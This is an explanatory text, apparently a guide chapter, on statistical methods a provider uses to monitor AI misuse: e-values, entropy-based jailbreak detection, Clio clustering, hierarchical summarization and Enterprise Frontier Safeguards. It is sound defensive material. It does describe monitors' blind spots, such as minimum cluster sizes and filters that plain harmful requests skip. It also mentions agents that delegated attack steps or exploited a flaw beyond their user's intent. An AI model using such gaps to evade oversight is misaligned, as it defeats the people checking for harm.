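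Both procedures can limit missed violations instead. The provider calibrates on labelled violations and picks the lowest λ that catches, say, 90% of them, accepting whatever false alarm rate results. Either guarantee assumes that live conversations resemble the labelled ones. This is a safer assumption for harmless traffic than for violations, which can change suddenly when a new jailbreak spreads.

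### Adding up weak signals

With a single threshold, ten slightly suspicious answers count for no more than one. This matters less if the monitor rereads the whole conversation each time, because its score can then reflect all ten. If it scores each turn separately, the provider has to combine the evidence across turns.

Suppose users ask the model to leave out safety warnings in 30% of turns in harmful conversations and 10% of turns in harmless ones. Each turn with such a request multiplies the odds that the conversation is harmful by 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3. Each turn without one multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. After ten turns, five of them with the request, the odds have risen by a factor of about 70. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the probability that this one is harmful rises from 0.1% to about 6.5%. That would justify reviewing the conversation but not suspending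 the account.

The calculation assumes that the signals are independent. If a user pastes the same template containing the request into every message, ten turns provide hardly more evidence than one. Two classifiers trained on the same examples cause a similar problem, because both may misread the same harmless phrase.

The product of 70 is an e-value, a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong. In a harmless conversation, the evidence is multiplied by 3 in 10% of turns and by about 0.78 in the other 90%, which averages to 1. The e-value can therefore reach 100 in at most 1% of harmless conversations, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1.

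The gambler's capital in an e-process is a series of such values, updated as evidence arrives. By Ville's inequality, the 1% limit also applies to the chance that the capital ever reaches 100, so the provider can check after every answer without knowing how long the conversation will last. In the example, a capital of 70 is too low for an alarm at the 1% limit, but one more request to leave out warnings would raise it to about 210.

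The guarantee depends on knowing how often the signal appears in harmless conversations. If the true figure is 15% instead of 10%, the evidence grows by an average of 11% per turn even in harmless conversations. After 20 turns, its average value is about 8 instead of 1, and the 1% limit no longer holds.

### A single threshold against e-values

Schirmer and colleagues compared their two thresholds with e-valuator, an e-process method from 2025. E-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step to estimate how much more probable the scores so far are in an unsafe sequence than in a safe one. One version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches a theoretical limit, such as 100 for a 1% false alarm rate. Another sets its limit from the highest ratios that labelled safe sequences reached. All the monitors used the same scores and calibration data.

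| Data | Unsafe outcome | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, with solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B | A wrong answer | A Qwen model that judges each step |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | A successful attack over one or more turns | Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier |
| FineHarm, with single answers | Harmful text | A small Qwen model fine-tuned for this data |

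The simple thresholds kept to their false alarm limits on all the data. E-valuator with the theoretical limit caught the most wrong solutions when the permitted false alarm rate was low, but on Mistral's solutions it exceeded permitted rates of 5% and 10%, probably because the guarantee applies to the exact probability ratio, which e-valuator has to estimate. E-valuator with the calibrated limit caught about as many wrong solutions as the stricter threshold. It caught the largest number of successful attacks in the red-teaming conversations, while the simple thresholds caught the largest number of harmful answers in FineHarm.

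The thresholds raised alarms earlier than e-valuator on all the data. On the maths problems, they did so about halfway through the solution, and e-valuator did so much later. The comparison slightly favours monitors that catch only blatant cases, because it averages each monitor's delay over only the sequences that monitor caught. Even so, a provider with good scores has little reason to start with e-valuator, which is more complicated.

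The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers in FineHarm with scores from the fine-tuned model, but less than 80% of the successful attacks with scores from Llama Guard. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needed almost no extra computation on Mistral's maths solutions, the probability Mistral gave to its least certain token in each step. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the monitors caught roughly half of the wrong solutions with this signal and over 90% with the Qwen model. The lowest false alarm limit in that comparison was 5%, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day for a provider with a million daily conversations. A provider would have to test how the methods compare at much lower rates.

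### Changes within one prompt

Some jailbreaks add text to the end of a request, and an automated search adjusts that text until the model complies. Older detectors look for improbable wording, which newer attacks avoid by producing fluent text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) instead measures the model's entropy, its uncertainty about what comes next, at each token. Requests without the added text, even harmful ones, have about the same entropy as the system prompt. The added text often raises the entropy and keeps it high.

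The detector uses the median token entropy of the system prompt as a baseline, subtracts it from the entropy of each token in the user's message, and adds up the differences in a CUSUM. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities. As with daily counts, the last point where the sum was zero estimates where the change begins, which here is the start of the appended text.

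The benchmark contained 1,012 prompts with appended text from five families of attack and 1,012 harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with wording about as improbable as that of the fluent attacks, so that improbability alone couldn't separate the two groups. On six open-weight models, the detector had F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.85. (F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The best detectors that looked for improbable wording in short stretches of text scored between 0.74 and 0.83, and on one model the difference was negligible.

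Most of the improvement came from accumulating evidence across tokens. On Llama 2 7B, testing each token's entropy separately gave an F1 of 0.70, a CUSUM on the same entropies gave 0.82, and a CUSUM on how improbable each token was gave 0.87.

About 80% of the prompts that triggered the detector on Llama 2 7B were attacks, and the first alarm always came inside the appended text. Together with the F1 score, the 80% figure implies that roughly one harmless prompt in five triggered an alarm. Ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms, since the benchmark's harmless prompts were unusually difficult, but the detector is still too imprecise to block anything without a further check.

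Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore also used the entropy detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, which takes about half a second per prompt. They tested this on a separate stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, it reduced calls to Llama Guard by 22% for the first version and 17% for the second. A higher threshold reduced them by 42% and 34% with almost the same F1. These savings are small next to the more than tenfold reduction in computation that Cunningham and colleagues achieved by putting a small classifier in front of a large one. More seriously, a plainly worded harmful request usually doesn't raise the entropy, so it would often skip Llama Guard. A provider could use this detector alongside its other filters, but not to decide whether those filters run.

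### Alarms before and after the failure

If the application streams an answer, an alarm can keep harmful text from the user only if it comes before that text. Schirmer and colleagues measured how much of a sequence the monitor had processed when it raised the alarm, which doesn't show whether the harm had already begun. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) mark the token where a failure begins, called the onset, and measure each alarm's timing relative to it.

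De Negri and colleagues studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Three open-weight models wrote ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked its marks in the test data. The researchers monitored for loops with linear probes trained to respond from 256 tokens before a loop began. They set the thresholds in advance so that at most 5% of normal answers in a validation set raised an alarm.

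In the loops that the probes detected on Apertus and Llama, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset, early enough to stop the answer. On Mistral, the median first alarm came after the onset. An alarm can come early by chance, but the probes did better than random alarms on all three models. Six simple formulas that used only the text or the model's confidence did barely better than random alarms.

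A detector's high accuracy score is little evidence that it catches failures early. When De Negri and colleagues moved the probe between layers of Apertus, its AUROC, the chance that it scores a failed answer above a normal one, stayed above 0.96. But at the best layer, the probe flagged seven times as large a share of the 256 tokens before the failure began as it did at the worst. A rule that only checks whether an answer has reached the length limit also has a nearly perfect AUROC, but it gives no advance warning.

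It is unclear how well this carries over to policy violations. A loop arises during the answer, but a violation usually starts with a request, so the monitor may detect signs of it before the model starts writing. An answer can also become harmful gradually, with no clear onset to measure from. A provider could still test its own monitor the same way by having people mark the first sentence the provider would have wanted to withhold.

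### Misuse spread over many requests

Some misuse involves no single conversation that would justify an alarm. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, against roughly 50 organisations. One agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, so a filter that examined one request at a time processed only fragments of the attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that each request made with a stolen customer key also looks ordinary, so the provider has to compare the activity with the account's normal use.

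Repeated looks also cause false alarms when flags are added up by account. At a false positive rate of 1% per conversation, a harmless account with 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag, but only a 0.34% chance of five or more. If each of the 40,000 accounts in the running example had 100 conversations, about 140 harmless accounts would still get five or more flags.

Linking related accounts can make weak evidence much stronger. About a quarter of harmless accounts with 100 conversations have two or more flags, so two flags alone don't justify an investigation. Suppose 20 such accounts share a payment method and have two flags each, for a total of 40. The provider would expect 20 flags if the accounts were harmless, and the chance of 40 or more is about 1 in 20,000. The provider has to link the accounts without looking at their flags, because picking the accounts with the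 most flags would always produce a suspicious group. It should also check for an innocent connection, such as a class of students working on the same assignment.

If every fragment looks harmless on its own, there may be no flags to add up. The monitor then has to examine the fragments together, which requires the provider to keep the text or at least a summary of it. Users can also adapt to monitoring, so a detector may catch a smaller share of future cases than of past ones.

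### Keeping the data

Many companies in regulated industries have used language models under zero data retention, where the provider discards prompts and answers after analysing them. Anthropic has still kept its safety classifiers' results for these customers, so it could count how often an account was flagged. But without the text, nobody can reread earlier requests in light of later ones or run an improved classifier on them.

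With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so the company can't detect it if it discards each interaction immediately. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic doesn't claim 30 days is how long detection requires. Thirty days is short for a baseline, since it contains only four or five of each weekday.

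The policy caused problems for customers. Banks and hospitals, for example, may have to change contracts and notify their own clients before another company can store their data, and rules on confidential material may limit who can read it. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged in a report that the policy would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt the same policy.

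### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or EFS, which it announced in September 2026 and opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Someone still stores the data for 30 days, but that is now the customer. The system works in four steps:

1. Prompts and answers go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer holds the encryption keys. Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer.
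2. Automated software searches the stored records for patterns across requests, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Metz reports that it does so in occasional 15-minute scans.
3. If the software finds a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers.
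4. The customer's security team retrieves the case and decides how to respond.

The same monitoring can detect an agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within that company's environment.

Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations, so the customer has to do any human review. Accounts differ on what the customer's reviewers can read. Abdullahi writes that they examine the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's team can't read directly. Both could be true if customers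 keep their own logs and use the identifiers to find the flagged transcripts. A customer without such logs would have little to review beyond the category of harm.

EFS also has gaps in coverage. According to Exame, on Anthropic's own platform it applies to requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for sending prompts to Claude. It doesn't automatically extend to data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch job results and the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts.

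OpenAI is developing a similar system. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes early tests of Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal without the underlying text. Customers can store the data themselves or leave it with OpenAI, encrypted with keys they control.

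Customer review works well when the customer is the victim, such as when a key is stolen or an agent goes beyond its instructions, because the customer knows its own staff and systems and has a strong incentive to act. It works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the report goes to the culprit. Anthropic limits this risk by restricting EFS to eligible organisations, and Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert, but without access to the related data.

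Anthropic can still use those alerts to count cases by customer and type of harm, and to notice when the number rises. But it depends on its customers' reports to find out whether the additional cases are real violations.

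## Finding kinds of misuse that nobody has listed

The detectors described so far use flags or scores, which depend on somebody having already described the harm. To find misuse that fits no description, a provider has to compare the conversations themselves with earlier ones and look for content that is new or becoming more common. Software can do this once it has converted each conversation into numbers.

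### Texts as points in space

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Embedding models give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so "my wifi box won't restart" ends up close to "how do I reset a router", although they share no words. One free model, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces 768 numbers per text, which are the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space.

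An embedding of a whole transcript mixes its subject with its language, tone and length. A provider can instead have a language model answer a question about each conversation, such as "What did the user ask for?", and embed the answer. The question determines which conversations count as similar. A question about the task puts phishing emails near genuine emails from banks, while a question about prompting style groups conversations that use the same jailbreak.

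The simplest use of embeddings is to measure how far a new conversation lies from past traffic. For example, the provider can calculate the distance from each new conversation to its tenth-nearest neighbour in last month's data, and flag the conversation if this distance is greater than 99.9% of the distances measured in an ordinary week. With a million conversations a day, this flags about 1,000 on an ordinary day. The method can pick out a single strange conversation, but it misses misuse that resembles ordinary requests.

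### Comparing two periods

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two whole sets of embeddings, such as last week's conversations (x) and this week's (y):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The kernel k measures the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, with σ controlling how quickly it falls. The first average covers pairs of different conversations from last week, the second covers pairs from this week, and the third covers pairs with one conversation from each. If the averages are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.29, MMD² is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.29, or 0.04. If the traffic hadn't changed, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² close to zero.

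To check whether an MMD² of 0.04 could be chance, the provider shuffles conversations between the two weeks many times, recomputes MMD² each time, and ranks the real value among the results, as with a scan statistic. Conversations from one account resemble each other, so the provider should shuffle whole accounts rather than individual conversations. Gao and colleagues also used an MMD test to compare models, with a kernel that counts matching tokens.

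After a significant result, the provider can find out what changed by scoring each of this week's conversations on its average similarity to this week's traffic minus its average similarity to last week's, then reading the highest-scoring ones.

The test is poor at finding small groups. If a share s of the traffic moves to a new topic, MMD² grows in proportion to s². Suppose the start of a school term moves 5% of conversations to new topics while a new kind of misuse accounts for 0.05%. If both are equally unlike the old traffic, the school term's effect on MMD² is 10,000 times as large.

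Testing slices of traffic separately makes misuse easier to detect when it is concentrated in one slice. If the 500 misuse conversations all come from a slice of 5,000, they make up 10% of it. Their effect on MMD² is then 40,000 times as large as in the full traffic, while chance variation is only about 200 times as large.

### Clusters that appear or grow

Clustering groups conversations with similar embeddings, and the provider can then count each group like any other slice. The most common method, k-means, starts with k centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

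Suppose a provider sorts its million daily conversations into 5,000 clusters. One cluster, which normally has 40 conversations a day, contains letters asking a phone company to move a number to a new SIM card. Fraudsters use such transfers to receive other people's login codes, but the provider has no classifier for this. If the provider accepts one false alarm every ten days across all 5,000 clusters, each cluster's daily test can have a false alarm rate of 0.002%. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the alarm limit for this cluster is 69 conversations a day.

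| Day | Conversations in the cluster | Accounts | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 42 | No |
| 2 | 38 | 37 | No |
| 3 | 57 | 51 | No |
| 4 | 84 | 72 | Yes |
| 5 | 126 | 103 | Yes |

The alarm comes on day 4, when the cluster has 44 more conversations than usual, or 0.004% of all traffic. The number of accounts rises too, so the increase doesn't come from a single customer. If the traffic had been split into only 500 clusters, the letters might have been in a cluster of 2,000 conversations about phone contracts, where 44 more would be about one standard deviation.

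The provider can't reliably compare cluster sizes from day to day if it clusters each day's traffic afresh. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs of the company's own clustering tool on the same data produce different clusters. Keeping the cluster centres fixed solves this for existing topics, but conversations about a new topic are then assigned to the nearest old cluster, where they are hard to notice.

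To find new topics, the provider can take equal samples of conversations from two weeks, cluster them together, and check which week each conversation came from. Most clusters should be split about evenly between the weeks. If 55 of the 60 conversations in a cluster come from the second week, and those 55 come from many accounts, the topic is almost certainly new or growing.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the clustering system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, including uses it hadn't anticipated. In August 2026 Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights. The published version works in five steps:

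1. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, reads each conversation and extracts facets, which are attributes such as the language or the user's request. It describes the request in at most two sentences. Ordinary code computes simple facets such as the number of turns.
2. The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 embeds the descriptions, and k-means groups them.
3. The larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 descriptions from each cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it. It then writes a name and a two-sentence summary that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.
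4. Claude sorts the clusters into broader categories and repeats this until a manageable number remain at the top. To fit the text into its context window, it works on neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters and then removes duplicate categories.
5. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the clusters by another facet, by growth rate or by the scores of safety classifiers.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, mostly for the first step. At that price, processing a million conversations a day would cost about $490 daily. They don't reveal the number of clusters, because knowing it would help attackers work out how much coordinated activity they could generate without forming their own cluster.

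To protect privacy, Claude leaves private details out of the descriptions and cluster summaries, and Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Another model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or small group, compared with about 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the cluster summaries.

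Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that such measures are not sufficient. They extracted private details from synthetic medical chats in a local copy of the system. Anthropic thinks attacks that use planted conversations are impractical on live traffic. Outside testers examined Anthropic's published clusters for two weeks and couldn't identify anyone.

For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

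### What the accuracy figures cover

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On 19,488 conversations about concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs, it assigned 84% to the right one of 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which affected both the test data and the analysis. Some categories also overlapped.

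These figures are weak evidence of whether Clio can find unlisted misuse. Clio formed its own small clusters, but Tamkin and colleagues gave it the correct broad categories to sort them into. When they ran it without these categories, they assessed the results only qualitatively and found them sensible. Each category contained around 1,000 conversations on average, so the test didn't measure whether Clio would find a rare one.

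People also checked the individual steps on real conversations. Of 200 descriptions written by Claude, 96% were accurate, and the errors were mostly descriptions of long conversations that left out a topic. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster. Anthropic cautions that these checks covered descriptions of a conversation's topic, so they don't measure how accurately Claude judges its own behaviour or a user's emotional state.

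### What Clio found

Clio's clearest successes involved coordination between accounts. It found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the usage policy, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded they belonged to an automated spam operation and banned them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure. Clio also led Anthropic to accounts reselling access to Claude.

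Simple text matching would have missed several of these cases because the wording varied. Clio could group them because it compares meanings.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 (not concerning) to 5 (extremely concerning). Tamkin and colleagues then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Clusters where they disagreed revealed likely mistakes:

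- The classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information.
- They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.
- They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.
- They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

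The comparison shows reviewers where missed violations are likely to be common. But Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison can't reveal violations that both Claude and the classifiers missed. In a check of 200 conversations, Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human reviewers' ratings. The 31% isn't the classifiers' sensitivity, since some of the role-play may have been allowed.

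Anthropic has published less about Clio's later safety work. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operation that sold political influence through more than 100 social media bots. The operation used Claude to write posts and to decide when each bot should like, share or comment. Anthropic investigated this and other cases with Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers, but doesn't specify which method it used to find each case.

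In 2026, three outside research groups used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some of the resulting clusters contained policy violations, although the studies were about topics such as work and emotions. Anthropic routinely passes such findings to its Safeguards team.

### Hierarchical summarization

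Clio looks for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic developed a second method, hierarchical summarization, to examine one account's activity in depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the method monitors the use of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Telling them apart requires looking at the account's other requests.

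The method has four steps:

1. A model summarises each interaction, including screenshots, in a few hundred tokens. The original can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single account, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use. The report cites representative interactions.
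3. The model assigns a harm tier, following instructions that define each tier and give examples. It can do this for single interactions as well as for whole accounts.
4. Staff read the reports on accounts that may be harmful. If they agree with a report, they check the interactions it cites and a random sample of others before Anthropic warns or bans the user.

The random sample is important because the model that flagged the account also selected the cited interactions. Reading only those could make an isolated violation look typical.

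The instructions also tell the model to report clearly harmful activity that fits none of the examples. It reported users' attempts to buy precursor chemicals and components for explosives, which the specification hadn't explicitly covered. This shows that a model can recognise an unlisted harm in live traffic. However, Sumers and colleagues don't report how many unlisted harms it missed, and explosives are an easy case because the danger is widely known. Apart from known red-teamers' activity, the most harmful behaviour they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

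The published quality ratings concern the first step, summarizing single interactions. Anthropic staff compared the summaries with the original interactions and rated them on a four-point scale. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful, with at most minor errors, and 98% sufficiently complete. The ratings don't measure how many harmful accounts the system finds. Sumers and colleagues also compared the harm tiers of whole accounts with human judgements, but they don't publish the results.

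Small error rates add up in step two. If 4% of summaries contain serious inaccuracies, an account with 300 interactions will have about 12 such summaries. A single invented detail could cause the model to write an inaccurate report, so staff need access to the original interactions.

### Why most new activity is harmless

The growing cluster of letters about SIM cards could have an innocent explanation. If a phone company replaced its old SIM cards, the number of letters and accounts would rise in the same way. Tax deadlines and new programming tools also change what people ask for, and they usually affect far more conversations than a new method of misuse does.

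Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for unknown harms in conversations about American politics and voting. Claude selected the conversations, and Clio clustered them. Many clusters were benign, such as explanations of the political system. Some needed closer investigation, but most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, which its policy already prohibited.

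Suppose that 20 of the day's million conversations involve an unlisted harm, and that the 1,000 most unusual conversations include five of them. Reviewers who read all 1,000 would find that 99.5% were harmless. Even if all 20 were among those 1,000, 98% of the conversations they read would be harmless.

The provider can improve on this by having a language model judge whether each unusual conversation is harmful. The table assumes that this model flags 90% of unlisted harms and 1% of harmless conversations.

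| Selection | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most unusual conversations | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| Judged harmful, from all traffic | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Unusual and judged harmful | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

Combining the two leaves about 15 conversations to read but misses over three quarters of the harm. It also works this well only if the model makes no more mistakes on unusual conversations than on ordinary ones. That assumption is optimistic, because unusual conversations are harder to judge.

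The same combination works for clusters. Clio can average the concern ratings in each cluster, and an analyst can start with clusters that are both growing and concerning. But an average can hide a small group. If 10 conversations in a cluster of 200 have the highest rating of 5 and the rest have a rating of 1, the average is only 1.2. The provider should also count the conversations with the highest rating in each cluster.

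A model can also exaggerate harm. Clio's instructions state a slight preference for cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that this produces more false positives and that Claude tends to find a problem when asked for one. For example, Claude can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends giving Claude the option to answer that nothing is notable, or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged. The second option could miss unlisted harms, because the classifier may not flag the conversations that contain them.

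Anthropic also recommends using classifiers with fixed categories, rather than cluster sizes, to measure how common a harm is. Once reviewers confirm a new kind of misuse, the provider can write a definition, build a classifier and monitor its flags with the usual statistical tests. Anthropic did something similar after summarising the activity of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It used the findings to update its classifiers and make its probes respond to more signs of high-risk behaviour.

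### Separating mild shifts from harmful ones

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for monitoring a model that makes predictions, such as a patient's risk of sepsis based on age and test results. The method treats a change in the patients as mild if it can adapt to it, and otherwise raises an alarm. Unlike the clustering methods, it needs the correct answer for each case.

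WATCH gives each new case a score, such as the size of the prediction error, and compares it with the scores of n past cases:

p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) ÷ (n + 1)

The new score counts as equal to itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If errors increase, low values of p become more common. This conformal p-value doesn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution.

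Each p-value then multiplies the capital of a betting scheme called an e-process by 1 + ε × (p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When nothing has changed, these factors average 1, so the capital is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value.

The standard version of this test also reacts to harmless changes. WATCH reduces these reactions by weighting past cases. If patients in their twenties become twice as common, past patients of that age count double in the p-value. A small classifier estimates the weights, as in the credit-risk method for comparing old and new records. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, using their distance from past cases, and determines when the weighting starts. Together, the two martingales suggest what kind of change has occurred.

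| Inputs | Weighted test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | No alarm | Mild shift |
| Changed | Alarm | Inputs too different for the method to adapt |
| Unchanged | Alarm | Similar inputs now have different correct answers |

In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed after 500 cases without making the predictions less reliable. The standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted martingale didn't. In a test on images, the standard martingale raised an alarm when under half the images were slightly altered in brightness, while the weighted martingale raised one only when 70% were severely altered.

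Prinster and colleagues also tested how quickly the methods detect harmful shifts, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases on three datasets. An older method that tracks prediction errors directly needed 537, 603 and 803. The standard martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so weighting reduces unnecessary alarms rather than speeding up detection.

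WATCH's advantage over older methods was smaller when the tests controlled average run length instead. With a target of 20,000 cases, WATCH needed 102, 156 and 143 cases, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the older method's continuous version. That version also gets slower to compute as data accumulate.

The guarantee is also narrower than Prinster and colleagues first claimed. They later added a missing assumption, that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. They report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments. The assumption may fail in live traffic, because a prompt that was popular yesterday influences today's users more than one that was popular last month.

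A language model provider would use embeddings as the inputs, its safety classifier's outputs as the predictions, and reviewers' judgments as the correct answers. Because violations are rare in random samples, a new jailbreak that defeated the classifier would barely affect the test. Monitoring the inputs requires no labels, but it detects only that the traffic has changed. Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tables and images, so its performance on conversations is unknown.

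### What minimum cluster sizes hide

Minimum cluster sizes remove small groups, however harmful they are. If a provider clusters a quarter of each day's traffic and discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations or 20 accounts, a new kind of misuse would need about 200 conversations a day to become visible. A single account with 10,000 such conversations would still be missed, because its cluster would contain only one account.

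Anthropic merges some small clusters instead of dropping them, so one description can cover unrelated activities. It also plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially in future research studies to protect privacy, which will probably reduce the number of violations those studies happen to uncover.

Switching off the minimums for safety investigations doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose five people ask for help with a new poison, and k-means puts them in a cluster with 195 chemistry students. The model that names the cluster is given 50 of the 200 descriptions, and there is about a 76% chance that those 50 include at least one of the five. But the model is told to choose a name that reflects most of the descriptions rather than one or two, so the name will probably be about chemistry homework.

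Clio can also overlook misuse that makes up only part of a conversation. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but Clio assigns each conversation to a single cluster. If someone asks for help with a poison after an hour of homework, the conversation may appear only in the homework cluster.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding an isolated case of extreme misuse. To find one, a provider needs methods that judge individual conversations or accounts, such as hierarchical summarization or self-assessment. These methods can also flag unlisted harms. According to its *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic also finds misuse through its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.

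## False alarms and the limits of human review

Somebody has to look into every alarm and decide whether a safety event is under way. How much work this creates depends on a figure that people often confuse with two others:

- false positives per conversation: the share of harmless conversations that a classifier flags
- false alarms per test: the chance that a detector raises an alarm on ordinary traffic
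- false alarms per week: the number of false alarms that reviewers receive

In the running example, a false positive rate of 1% produces 9,990 false flags a day, or about 70,000 a week. The baseline already includes these flags, so they don't cause alarms by themselves. If the provider tests only the daily total, with a fixed limit of three standard deviations, it gets one false alarm every 741 days, or about 0.01 a week. If it uses the same classifier but tests 2,000 slices every hour, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per test, it runs 336,000 tests and gets 336 false alarms a week.

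If reviewers can handle only five false alarms a week, the Bonferroni correction gives a rate per test of 5 ÷ 336,000, or 0.0015%.

The false positive rate matters most when it changes. An increase from 1% to 1.1% raises the daily total by 1.8 standard deviations, which can set off a false alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one real safety event occurs each week and the detector always catches it. If the detector also raises 48 false alarms a day, reviewers receive 337 alarms a week, and only one is correct. Its precision is about 0.3%.

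Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument in 2000 about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Only 20 records in a million are then worth an alarm. The precision follows from Bayes' theorem:

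precision = detection rate × base rate ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate of intrusions is 20 in a million. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are correct. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does.

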